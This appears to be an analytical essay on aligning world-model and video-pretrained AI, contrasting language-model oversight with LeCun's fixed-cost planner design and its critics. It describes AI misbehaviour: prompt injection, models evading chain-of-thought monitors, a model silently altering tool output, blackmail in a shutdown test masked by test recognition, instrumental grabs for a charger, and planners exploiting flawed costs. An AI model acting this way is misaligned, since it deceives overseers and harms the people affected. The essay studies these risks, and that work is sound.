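# Aligning AI built on world models and video pretraining without a language interface

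## What a language interface gives the people who oversee a model

Nearly everything people now do to keep a language model aligned depends on its reading and writing text. Developers write its instructions and the principles it trains on, read the reasoning it writes before an answer, and have recently begun to read some of its internal states as lists of words. Some researchers expect general AI to come instead from world models, which learn from video and sensor data to predict what follows from a situation, usually given an action. A search procedure called a planner can then try out actions in the world model and pick those with the best predicted results. Such a system need not understand or produce any words, so by default its overseers have none of these ways to direct or check it. But all of these tools have flaws, so a fair comparison has to consider how well they work in practice.

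### Telling a model what to do

A sentence can express structure that is hard to convey through any other signal. "Clear the table, but leave anything with handwriting on it, and if you find medicine, stop and ask" contains a task, an exception and a condition, and it covers objects that may not be in the room. It also takes effect immediately, because the text becomes part of the model's input and every later prediction depends on it. Overseers can change the rule without collecting data or retraining the model.

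But anyone who can put text in front of the model can use the same channel. A web page or a file can contain a planted command, an attack called prompt injection, so developers have to train models to recognize whose instructions to follow. One OpenAI project, IH-Challenge, trains models to prioritize trusted instructions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, Astra resists such attacks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is still some way from being immune to them.

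Telling a model not to think about something can also bring that thing into its internal activity. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude language models copy out a sentence while told to think about an unrelated concept, told to ignore it, or given no mention of it. They then measured how often the concept appeared in the models' internal activity. It almost never appeared when it wasn't mentioned. It appeared some of the time when the models were told to ignore it, though far less often than when they were told to think about it. Blunter "don't think about X" wording suppressed it less well. These results concern internal activity and aren't evidence of disobedience, but they matter to anyone drafting a long list of prohibitions, because naming something can make the model represent it to some degree.

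Developers can also use language to train the model. A developer can write down general principles, as OpenAI does in its public Model Spec, and have a model use them to write training answers. Human raters, or networks that imitate them, score the results. Gurnee and colleagues tried an unusual version of this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They cut off transcripts of tasks partway, added a question that invited reflection, and had a model write a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles. Then they trained Haiku only on the reflections, not on the behaviour itself.

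The tests did not ask the model to reflect. In one, Haiku had to report on progress in 27 long transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, where 0 means openly admitting the invention and 1 means presenting it as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. On 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions hid a deceptive aim, a similar score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. A language model did the grading, and the researchers do not know how broadly the technique generalises. More generally, if a scorer rewards something other than what people want, a model can learn to produce what the scorer rewards.

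These instructions and principles would be of little use if someone first had to define "medicine" or "without permission". A model learns such concepts from human text, along with much about how people feel about them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the same study, compares a finished assistant with a version that has only learned to predict text. In the example, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine and seems unaware of the danger. Internal activity for "WARNING" and "dangerous" appears in the finished assistant while it is still reading the message, but in the other version only once it starts writing a reply. So the concept comes from the text, and later training adds the habit of reacting to it straight away. The same text also contains blackmail, fraud and excuses, so a model that learns a norm from it also learns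 many ways to break that norm.

### Reading the reasoning it writes

Given a hard question, a language model can write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Each word it writes becomes input for the next, so the model can use the text to work out the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that it does. When they suppressed the most word-like part of the model's internal activity, its performance on a set of school maths problems held up much better if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They interpret this to mean that the model had written down what it would otherwise have to keep track of internally. If so, an overseer who reads the steps is reading text that the answer depends on.

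But written reasoning can leave out the computation that mattered, or misreport it. When researchers told a model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, it wrote only the sentence, while activity representing "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its layers. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and did not disclose the change.

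The "monitorability" of a chain of thought, meaning how much a reader can detect from it, also varies between models and has recently fallen. In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers signed a paper that, according to Gizmodo, called this kind of oversight valuable but "fragile". OpenAI then found in its CoT-Control tests that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in the chain of thought, which was somewhat reassuring. But OpenAI says its new model, Astra, is better at controlling it than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

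OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and on its alignment evaluations Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The chain of thought has become a worse tool for monitoring, though on this evidence the model's behaviour has not got worse. People still need that tool most when a model does misbehave, and OpenAI concludes that auditing must develop beyond the chain of thought.

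Architecture could weaken it further. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the computation through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work per written word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies might extend the technique until no human can follow a model's reasoning steps. If that happens, language models will lose this advantage over world models without words.

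### Putting names on internal states

Overseers can also look inside the model. At each position in the text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, translates the list directly into words by computing a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. Lists from earlier layers don't translate directly, so Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate them approximately.

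The lens starts from a small nudge. Change the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ slightly, and the final states at that position and at later ones shift as well. A matrix called the Jacobian holds these sensitivities. On any single prompt it mixes the general meaning of a state with the accidents of that prompt, so the researchers average over positions and over a thousand prompts. With $z_u$ for the final state at position $u$, the average is

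$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\;t,\;u\ge t}\;\frac{\partial z_u}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

To read a state $h$ from layer $\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix, rescale the result and apply the unembedding, which gives every token a score:

$$\text{scores}(h) = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h)$$

The output is a ranked list of the words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to a token. Combinations of a few such directions, usually no more than 25, form what the researchers call the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, a small shared channel that many specialised brain processes can read from.

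A plausible list of words proves little on its own, so they edited the states. To exchange a source concept $s$ for a target $t$, they put the two directions side by side, $V=[v_s\;v_t]$, read off the state's coordinates along them, $c=V^{\dagger}h$, swap the two entries (the operation $\sigma$), and write the result back:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c)-c)$$

The swap leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged. When told to think of a sport, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose soccer, but swapping "soccer" for "rugby" made it name rugby. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens though the word was nowhere in the text. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. A single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent.

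The edits fail fairly often. Across 50 two-step questions, the expected new answer ranked first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A test of whether one edit carries over to many kinds of question succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the edit was applied at double strength. The failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept had been only weakly active.

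The readable part, the J-space, holds a median of only 6–7% of the variance in the model's representation of a concept. Yet swaps along that part alone pushed the new concept into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps along all the rest. Other behaviour does not depend on it. After a swap of "Spanish" for "French", the model calls a Spanish passage French and offers Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language, but it still continues the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Well-practised processing bypasses the J-space, so bad behaviour that is well practised might bypass it too.

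Researchers have still used the lens to find things that were not visible in the output. One test scenario tempts the model to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space early on. When the researchers removed the directions for words of this kind, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising a test, which makes tests less reliable for checking whether the instructions and principles above have worked. The researchers checked the reflection training in the same way. Removing 176 directions related to ethics and reflection raised Haiku's dishonesty score from 0.07 back up to 0.22, so most of that improvement depended on internal states that correspond to words.

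Gurnee and colleagues are frank about the limits. The lens can name only concepts that have a single-token name, some readouts make no sense to anyone, and the first third of the layers yields almost nothing. They decline to claim that watching the J-space is sufficient for monitoring. On the silent early layers, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a partial explanation. Write $f$ for the function that maps a state to the average of the final states that follow it. If the states have a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the best linear predictor of $f$:

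$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \operatorname{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\operatorname{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Real states are not Gaussian and $f$ is nonlinear. In the open model Qwen3-8B, the resulting errors were larger in layers further from the output. An empty readout from an early layer may therefore be due to errors in the lens, even if the layer contains information.

A more serious limit for oversight is that the lens returns a bag of concepts without showing how they relate. "Assistant", "user" and "deceive" could describe an assistant deceiving a user or a user deceiving an assistant. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested by intervention whether the J-space records who fills which role, and found no causal evidence that it does. In two of the three models, however, edits along the same directions changed what the model reported about roles. A monitor would then see the model's reports of who does what, but not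 the information the model uses to assign the roles.

The basic effect also appears in models other than Claude. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) covers 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, pushing along a word's direction at middle depth made that word the top candidate for 92–100% of the words tested. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) documents a similar division between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images as well as text.

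### The same handles on a robot

Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, start as models of images and text, and developers then train them to output robot actions. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, asked whether the words survive. They looked at the feedforward layers, each of which adds up fixed vectors with weights that depend on the input:

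$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i [f_\theta(x)]_i\, w_\theta^{(i)}$$

Each vector $w_\theta^{(i)}$ is in the same space as the model's output, so it has a list of most likely tokens, and a person can label it "slow" or "up" from that list. In a sample of ten vectors per layer, the robot model π0's vectors had recognisable themes about as often as those of the image-and-text model it came from, even though π0's training rewarded only actions.

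To steer the model, the researchers chose a cluster of vectors with a common theme and held its weights at a constant value. In simulation, "fast" clusters made OpenVLA's arm move about 28% further on average than "slow" clusters did. On a real UR5 arm, "low" gave the lowest path for a toy penguin on its way to a basket. In a second task, "slow" produced the smallest computed movements, but the arm executed only the unsteered actions while the researchers computed what the steered model would have done. Both interventions had more effect than adding descriptive words to the prompt, while "high" and "fast" looked much like no intervention. The researchers also warn that one cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which a safety engineer would want to distinguish.

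Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, doubt that naming features by vocabulary words works as well for robot actions, which lie outside the vocabulary. They edited internal features found by another method, and the effects depended on the architecture. In OpenVLA, edits to single features measurably lowered task success. In π0.5, which produces continuous actions in a separate module, edits to the language part had little effect, while edits to nearly any choice of high-scoring features in the action module made it collapse. Häon and colleagues had steered OpenVLA and a version of π0, both of which reuse rare vocabulary tokens as codes for actions. Steering through vocabulary-named features therefore probably works best where actions are still encoded as vocabulary tokens.

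A correct internal state does not guarantee a correct movement either. In the robot models studied in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), small trained probes recovered the grounding from internal activity with over 99% success, and the fault arose later, as the models turned their internal state into action.

Gurnee and colleagues suspect that Claude's readable states are verbal because the model can act only through words, and that a system with other outputs might develop a less verbal workspace. The Jacobian in their formula, $J_\ell$, could still be computed for a world model without language, because any differentiable network has one. But the model would have no unembedding matrix $W_U$ to map directions to words, so the directions would lead only to pixels or to the unnamed numbers by which the model represents a scene. People would have to supply the names by training probes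 on labelled examples or by attaching language to the finished model.

Any method for controlling a model without words therefore has five questions to answer:

1. Can people state a condition, an exception or a prohibition, and change it without retraining?
2. Can general principles and feedback shape what the model does in cases nobody demonstrated?
3. Does the model arrive with human concepts and norms, or must someone supply them?
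4. Does it produce steps that people can read before it acts, and does the action depend on those steps?
5. Can people name its internal states, and does editing a named state change behaviour as the name predicts?

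## Writing the objective into the agent as a fixed cost

A planner that takes no instructions in words still needs a way to rank outcomes. The most direct option is for engineers to write the ranking into the machine as a number to minimise. The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, who chairs AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, he describes the company's work as AI for the physical world and therefore not about language.

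The proposal comes from a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which describes an agent with six modules. A perception module, or encoder, turns sensor input into a latent state, the list of numbers by which the agent represents a situation internally. A world model predicts the states that would follow from imagined actions. An actor searches for good actions, a cost module scores each state, and a short-term memory stores the states and their scores. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

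### What goes into the cost

The cost module gives each latent state $s$ a single number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort. The number has an intrinsic part and a learned part, the critic:

$$C(s)=\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i\,IC_i(s)}_{\text{intrinsic cost}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{l}v_j\,TC_j(s)}_{\text{critic}}$$

Engineers write the intrinsic terms $IC_i$, and no later training can alter them. For a robot, they would cover overloaded joints, dangerous heat and a low battery. They could also include drives, so that the cost might fall when a legged robot stands up, or when people nearby are joyful or praise it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints to the list. LeCun wants these terms fixed so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour as it learns.

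The intrinsic cost measures only the present moment, so the critic learns to predict what is coming. The memory stores each state with its time and its intrinsic cost. Training takes a past state $s_\tau$, looks up the intrinsic cost a little later, at $\tau+\delta$, and reduces the gap between that and the critic's prediction:

$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta})-TC(s_\tau)\rVert^2$$

A state that usually comes before an empty battery therefore gets a high score while the battery is still half full.

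The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, which lets one agent pursue different subgoals at different times. It can also disable an "immutable" cost term by setting its $u_i$ to zero, even though the term itself stays exactly as the engineers wrote it. LeCun wants changes to the intrinsic weights to stay simple, because complicated ones could make the basic drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control. He leaves the flexible reweighting to the critic. But he also calls the configurator, the module that could switch off a guardrail, the "most mysterious" part of the proposal, and he leaves open how it would learn to split a task into subgoals.

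### One plan, step by step

In later lectures LeCun divides the cost by purpose. A task cost measures how far the agent ends up from its goal, and guardrail costs penalise unsafe states along the way. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, applies the guardrails to the entire predicted trajectory, and LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture from April, keeps that arrangement. Combined with the 2022 equations, the planner's problem looks like this:

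$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\;C_{\text{task}}(s_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{g}\lambda_g\,G_g(s_t)$$

$$\text{where}\quad s_0=\text{Enc}(x),\qquad s_{t+1}=\text{Pred}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $x$ is the sensor input, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $\lambda_g$ is the weight on guardrail $G_g$.

Suppose a robot has to carry a pot of hot soup to a table, and a child is standing on the shortest route. The encoder turns the camera image into $s_0$. The actor proposes walking straight ahead, and the world model predicts the resulting states. In this prediction, the pot reaches the table, so the task cost is 0, but it passes close to the child, which adds a cost of 8. The planner then changes the actions, either by trying other sequences or by following the gradient of the total cost back through the world model. It finds a detour that never comes near the child but leaves the pot slightly short of the table,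 for a task cost of 1. The planner chooses the detour because its total cost is 1, compared with 8 for the direct route. The robot executes only the first action, then looks again and replans, so it can react if the child moves.

Engineers call this loop model-predictive control, and it is decades old. LeCun changes it by having the agent learn its world model, and part of its cost, from data.

The choice of route depends on the weights. If $\lambda$ for the child were 0.1 instead of 1, the straight route would cost 0.8 and beat the detour. LeCun calls the guardrails constraints, but in a sum like this one they are penalties, and a planner will violate a guardrail if doing so reduces the task cost by more than the penalty. Making a guardrail absolute would take a very large penalty or a separate component that can veto actions.

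For longer tasks, LeCun stacks several world models. His example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris and predicts that the traveller will first be at an airport. Distance to the airport then becomes the task cost for the level below, which plans how to get to the street and find a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level. The agent can't know the traffic in advance, so extra variables represent the unknowns, and the planner can minimise either the average or the worst-case cost.

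None of this involves words, so some instructions are hard to specify. A user can tell a language model in one sentence, "Clear the table, but leave anything with handwriting on it." In LeCun's design, an engineer has to supply a function of the latent state that rises when a handwritten page moves, and must first find out how the latent state represents handwriting. Each further exception needs another function and another weight.

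### Safe by design

LeCun's 2024 slides promise systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and his 2026 slides again list "controllable and safe" among AMI Labs' aims. The target of the comparison is the language model. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, he argues, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

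$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1%, a hundred-token answer is correct only 37% of the time. But the formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, and models that check and revise their reasoning recover from some. A world model that predicts each state from the previous one can also accumulate errors.

LeCun's better argument is that fine-tuning can only correct the kinds of question somebody thought to include, and there is always a long tail of others (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). An objective-driven agent recomputes its cost in every situation, including ones nobody trained it for. Its engineers also know which module holds the objective, and explicit plans may be easier for people to inspect before the agent acts.

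However, the design ensures only that the agent minimises the cost as its own modules estimate it, not that this cost describes what people want.

Even that much holds only while the agent is planning. Planning is slow, so the 2022 paper includes a faster mode, in which the agent trains a reactive policy $a=A(s)$ to imitate the planner's choices. The policy then acts without running the world model or computing the cost. On his 2026 slides, LeCun says that language-model agents map states directly to actions in this way, and he offers planning as the alternative. But a robot that has carried soup so often that it no longer plans does the same. No guardrail checks its next step, and its good behaviour depends on how well its training generalises.

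LeCun's confidence extends to AI in general. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports an interview, published by Fortune on 1 October, in which he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and called this year's incidents with rogue agents "totally preventable". In one of them, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and the sandboxes that should have contained them were leaky. He had already called extinction fears "extremely destructive" in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). Talking to James Manyika of Google, he predicted that when AI systems are better than people at research, "we will still be their boss."

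He may well be right about the sandboxes, but his account of the agents also describes how a badly written cost fails. An agent that minimises a fixed cost does whatever lowers that cost, including anything harmful that the engineers forgot to penalise.

### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what advanced AI will look like but disagrees with him about the intrinsic cost. He starts with hunger, pain and curiosity, three drives that LeCun suggests for it.

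A robot's fixed cost might include hunger, in the form of a penalty for a low battery. If people control the charger, they might not recharge the robot. That risk is smaller if the robot can charge itself without asking. A planner with a good enough world model will therefore assign a lower cost to plans that give the robot control of the charger, or that coax people into plugging it in. Pain has the same effect because people might damage the robot or fail to protect it, and curiosity does too because people might not give it enough new experiences. This happens even if nobody writes a desire for power into the cost, because power, resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Alignment researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence.

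Deleting the three drives would not solve this. Curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn, and LeCun wants future systems to correct their world models by trying actions whose results they cannot predict with confidence. Useful goals create the same incentives. Byrnes gives the example of designing a better solar cell, which is easier with more resources and impossible if the agent is shut down. He also does not accept that treating the machines well would be enough, because people who lack kindness often cooperate only while it benefits them.

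This objection is more serious the further ahead the agent looks. A soup-carrying robot that plans three steps ahead, with a world model that does not represent human intentions, will never plan to seize its charger. But LeCun includes the critic to account for consequences beyond the planned steps. If the battery tended to run flat when people held the charger, the critic will learn to assign such situations a high cost. The objection is therefore weak for today's robots, but it becomes stronger as robots gain the abilities LeCun hopes to build.

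To outweigh these incentives, the cost would need terms that make the agent care about people. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write those terms. Kind humans show that some mechanism can produce such care, but he can't rule out that it requires growing up in a human body and a human community.

LeCun's paper has only a few phrases on the subject, about joy, praise and pain, so Byrnes turned them into a procedure that engineers could follow. A robot flails around and records video. People rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: is the robot interacting with humans, are nearby humans experiencing joy, is it in human company, is a human praising it, and is a human in pain? A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counting against the rest. The engineers then freeze this "Prosociality Score Model" and put it into the intrinsic cost. With equal weights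 and ratings $q_1$ to $q_5$, the term is, up to a constant factor,

$$IC_{\text{social}}=-(q_1+q_2+q_3+q_4)+q_5$$

A pleasant family dinner might score 8, 7, 9 and 2 on the first four questions and 1 for pain, for a cost of −25. If the robot instead straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until, in their delirium, they thank it again and again, it scores 10 on each of the first four questions and the minimum of 1 for pain. The cost is then −39, the lowest the formula allows.

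Nothing has malfunctioned in this case. The network's answers to all five questions were correct, and none of the questions was about consent or health. Byrnes thinks something like this is fairly likely, though he does not predict this exact outcome.

A trained network will also make mistakes, especially on scenes unlike its training footage. Byrnes imagines an agent whose cost falls when it watches films of happy people. The agent starts making such films and finds that certain odd textures lower the cost more than any real person does. The critic makes errors too, because it has to estimate the future intrinsic cost of plans unlike anything in its past, such as deploying a technology nobody has built before.

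Searching for the cheapest plan makes both kinds of error more dangerous. Write the estimated cost of a plan $p$ as its true cost plus an error:

$$\hat C(p)=C^*(p)+\varepsilon(p)$$

The planner picks the plan with the lowest $\hat C$, which favours plans with a large negative error. Suppose every available plan has a true cost of 10 and the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of a thousand plans will appear to cost about 6.8 on average, and the best of a million about 5.1, so more search lowers the chosen plan's estimated cost without changing its true cost. Planning by gradient can be worse, because it follows the slope of the estimated cost even where the slope exists only because of an error. Researchers craft images that fool classifiers in much the same way. A planner can also exploit errors in the world model's predictions.

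Language models face flawed scorers during training. LeCun's agent would optimise against one every time it planned an action.

### Can the design be repaired?

Roman Leventov's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes additions to LeCun's hierarchical design. The main one is an "Altruism Controller", which keeps statistics on how much of a plan's score comes from social terms and how much from instrumental ones such as power or resources. It would be normal for battery use to dominate a robot's plan for moving its arm, but if it dominated the plan for a whole day among people, the controller would raise an alarm and make the agent replan at a higher level or reconfigure itself.

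The controller could catch a robot scheming to control its charger, but not the heroin plan, which scores extremely well on the social terms and so would look like altruism. Leventov admits that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it, but he adds that a robot able to tamper with the controller could also tamper with the "immutable" cost.

He also suggests adding components to the critic that score plans against human standards in ethics, psychology, science and other disciplines. These might help a little, since a bad plan would have to score well on all of them. But each component is another trained network that can make errors, and Leventov isn't sure that such a network can learn a discipline like ethics from examples. People also disagree about the standards. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinion counted, he would have no idea what code to write.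 Leventov's defence is that the usual methods for language models have no proof of safety either. That is true, but it gives up the advantage that alignment "by design" was supposed to have over fine-tuning.

LeCun's answer to such worries is that engineers will resolve them as they build. He told an audience in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He said that turbojets did not exist yet, and that they eventually became "incredibly reliable and safe" (Fortune, 2023).

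Trial and error is a good answer for a robot that clears tables. If a bad cost produces broken plates, the engineers change the cost. Byrnes accepts that trial and error helps, but he doubts that it will be enough. After engineers patch one exploit of a learned score, a stronger planner may find another that the weaker one never reached. Jet engines don't pose this problem because they don't search for gaps in their tests. Byrnes also worries that if the other modules mature first, somebody could publish a recipe for capable agents with no regard for people before anyone has a recipe for agents that care about them. The turbojet comparison works as long as failures stay small enough to learn from, and Byrnes argues that a capable agent's failures might not.

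### When the latent space keeps learning

A commenter on Byrnes's post also pointed out that the intrinsic cost would read latent states, whereas his example scores video frames. LeCun's paper supports this reading. Byrnes agreed that scoring latent states might make the score generalise somewhat better, since the encoder might discard a strange texture. But it makes labelling harder. Someone may feel physically well while in deep distress, and a rater would have to know which of these a latent state represents before judging it good or bad.

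He then asked how a cost that never changes could read a latent space that does. The agent keeps learning from what it sees, so the meaning of its latent numbers can shift. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, the distance from a knife to the nearest hand and the brightness of the room. The engineers write a guardrail $G(s)=-s_1$, so that more distance means less cost. Later, after more training, the two numbers have traded places. Write $Q$ for the swap and $s'$ for the encoding of what actually happened next. LeCun's proposed type of world model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, predicts latent states instead of pixels. A JEPA trains by comparing predicted latent states with encoded ones, and the swap leaves that comparison exactly as it was:

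$$\lVert Q\,\text{Pred}(s,a)-Q\,s'\rVert^2=\lVert \text{Pred}(s,a)-s'\rVert^2$$

The same is true of any rotation. SIGReg, one of the training methods on LeCun's 2026 slides, pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, so its penalty is also the same for the old and new arrangements. The world model predicts just as well as before, but the guardrail still reads the first number, which is now brightness. The knife's distance from the hand no longer affects the guardrail's cost, and the planner can lower that cost by switching on the lights.

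A real encoder would drift gradually, which would make the change harder to notice. The critic would learn the mistake too, because it trains on the intrinsic cost.

Engineers could freeze the encoder, but then the agent could not learn to represent a hazard missing from its training videos. They could instead refit the cost to labelled examples after each update, but then the cost would no longer be fixed, and every refit could introduce new errors. In the comments under Byrnes's post, Leventov suggests letting the upper levels of the world model learn so slowly that they barely change within five years, which would give people time to keep up. The lower levels could still adapt quickly, but a new kind of danger might take years to reach the levels that make long-term plans.

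## Showing the agent its goal as an image or an embedding

A user who wants a cup on a shelf can photograph a cup on that shelf instead of writing a cost function. The encoder turns the photograph into a latent state, the goal embedding, and the planner searches for actions that should bring the agent's latent state close to it. Nobody has to know how the latent state represents cups. The user can also change the task by supplying a new photograph, without retraining.

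### From a photograph to a plan

The distance to the goal embedding takes the place of the hand-written task cost in LeCun's design. The world model predicts the final state $s_T$ as before. With $x_g$ for the photograph, the planner solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\;\lVert s_T-s_g\rVert^2,\qquad s_g=\text{Enc}(x_g)$$

The squared distance compares the predicted final state with the goal number by number, squares each difference and adds up the results.

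Most planners of this kind search with the cross-entropy method. The planner draws perhaps 300 random action sequences, runs each one through the world model and keeps the 30 that end nearest the goal. It fits a bell curve to those 30, draws the next 300 from it, and repeats this for 10 to 30 rounds. The robot usually carries out the first action or first few before it replans.

Following the gradient of the cost has so far worked worse than the cross-entropy method, although it sounds more efficient. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on Push-T, a simulated task where a small pusher must slide a T-shaped block until both match a target picture. Without replanning, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 86% of trials and gradient descent in 28%.

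### How well the planners work

DINO-WM uses DINOv2, an image model trained on pictures without captions, as its encoder. DINOv2 divides each image into 196 patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers. Zhou and colleagues froze DINOv2 and trained only a predictor, using recordings of actions and the images that followed, with no rewards. They recorded 2,000 runs of random movement in a simple maze. For Push-T, they used 18,500 runs made by replaying expert demonstrations with added noise.

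With replanning, DINO-WM reached the goal in 98% of maze trials, 92% of trials with a two-jointed arm and 90% of Push-T trials. DreamerV3, a world model that normally learns from rewards, succeeded in 30% of Push-T trials when trained on the same data without rewards. DINO-WM needs a lot of data, and its success rate on Push-T was only 8% when it was trained on 200 runs. It succeeded in 34% of trials when trained on four block shapes and tested on two new ones. One round of planning took 53 seconds. Zhou and colleagues add that the recordings have to cover the states and actions a task will need, and have to include the actions themselves, which internet video lacks.

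V-JEPA 2-AC, from Meta, avoids part of the second limit and runs on real robots. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video with no action labels. They then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings with no task or success labels. The planner minimizes the sum of absolute differences, $\lVert s_T-s_g\rVert_1$, instead of squared differences, but otherwise works as above.

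The team tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and ran each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations and also accepts goal images.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
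| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

Each figure in this table comes from 20 trials, so small differences mean little. For example, the arm scored higher at picking up and placing the cup than at grasping it, probably by chance. But on most tasks that involve objects, the gap between the two models is too large to be explained by chance.

Each action took 16 seconds to plan, so a pick-and-place run of 18 actions needs almost five minutes of planning. A planner built on Cosmos, a generative world model that predicts video, took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples, and it never completed a pick-and-place task.

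Assran and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their planner. It must infer the direction of the arm's axes from the image, and the robot's base is often out of view, so the team moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. Long plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. They also note that people outside a laboratory may find it more natural to state a goal in words.

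In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) present a much smaller and faster model. They trained its encoder and predictor together from scratch in a few hours on one graphics card. The model has 15 million parameters and reduces each image to 192 numbers. It completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It still plans only over short horizons and depends on varied recordings, and it did worse than competing models in the simplest environment, two rooms joined by a door.

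Comparing success rates across such papers is risky. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026) found that two research groups' versions of that two-room environment differed by 81 deletions, 86 additions and 18 other changes. In May, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) published *stable-worldmodel*, a shared benchmark that tested the main planners under the same conditions. LeWorldModel scored 94% on Push-T and DINO-WM 92%, but DINO-WM led by 86% to 72% on a task in which a simulated arm moves a cube.

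The same benchmark included a policy that is given the goal image and imitates recorded behaviour without planning. It scored 75% on Push-T and 84% on the cube, so planning does not always score higher. But such a policy has no cost function, so engineers have nowhere to add a guardrail.

### When the background changes colour

Those scores come from situations much like the training data, which showed experts. When the benchmark team instead took start and goal pictures from recordings of a pusher moving at random, LeWorldModel's score fell from 94% to 50.8%. The team also changed one feature of the scene at a time. PLDM, in the table below, is an earlier planner that, like LeWorldModel, learns its encoder from scratch.

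| Change to the scene | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the green landmark | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |

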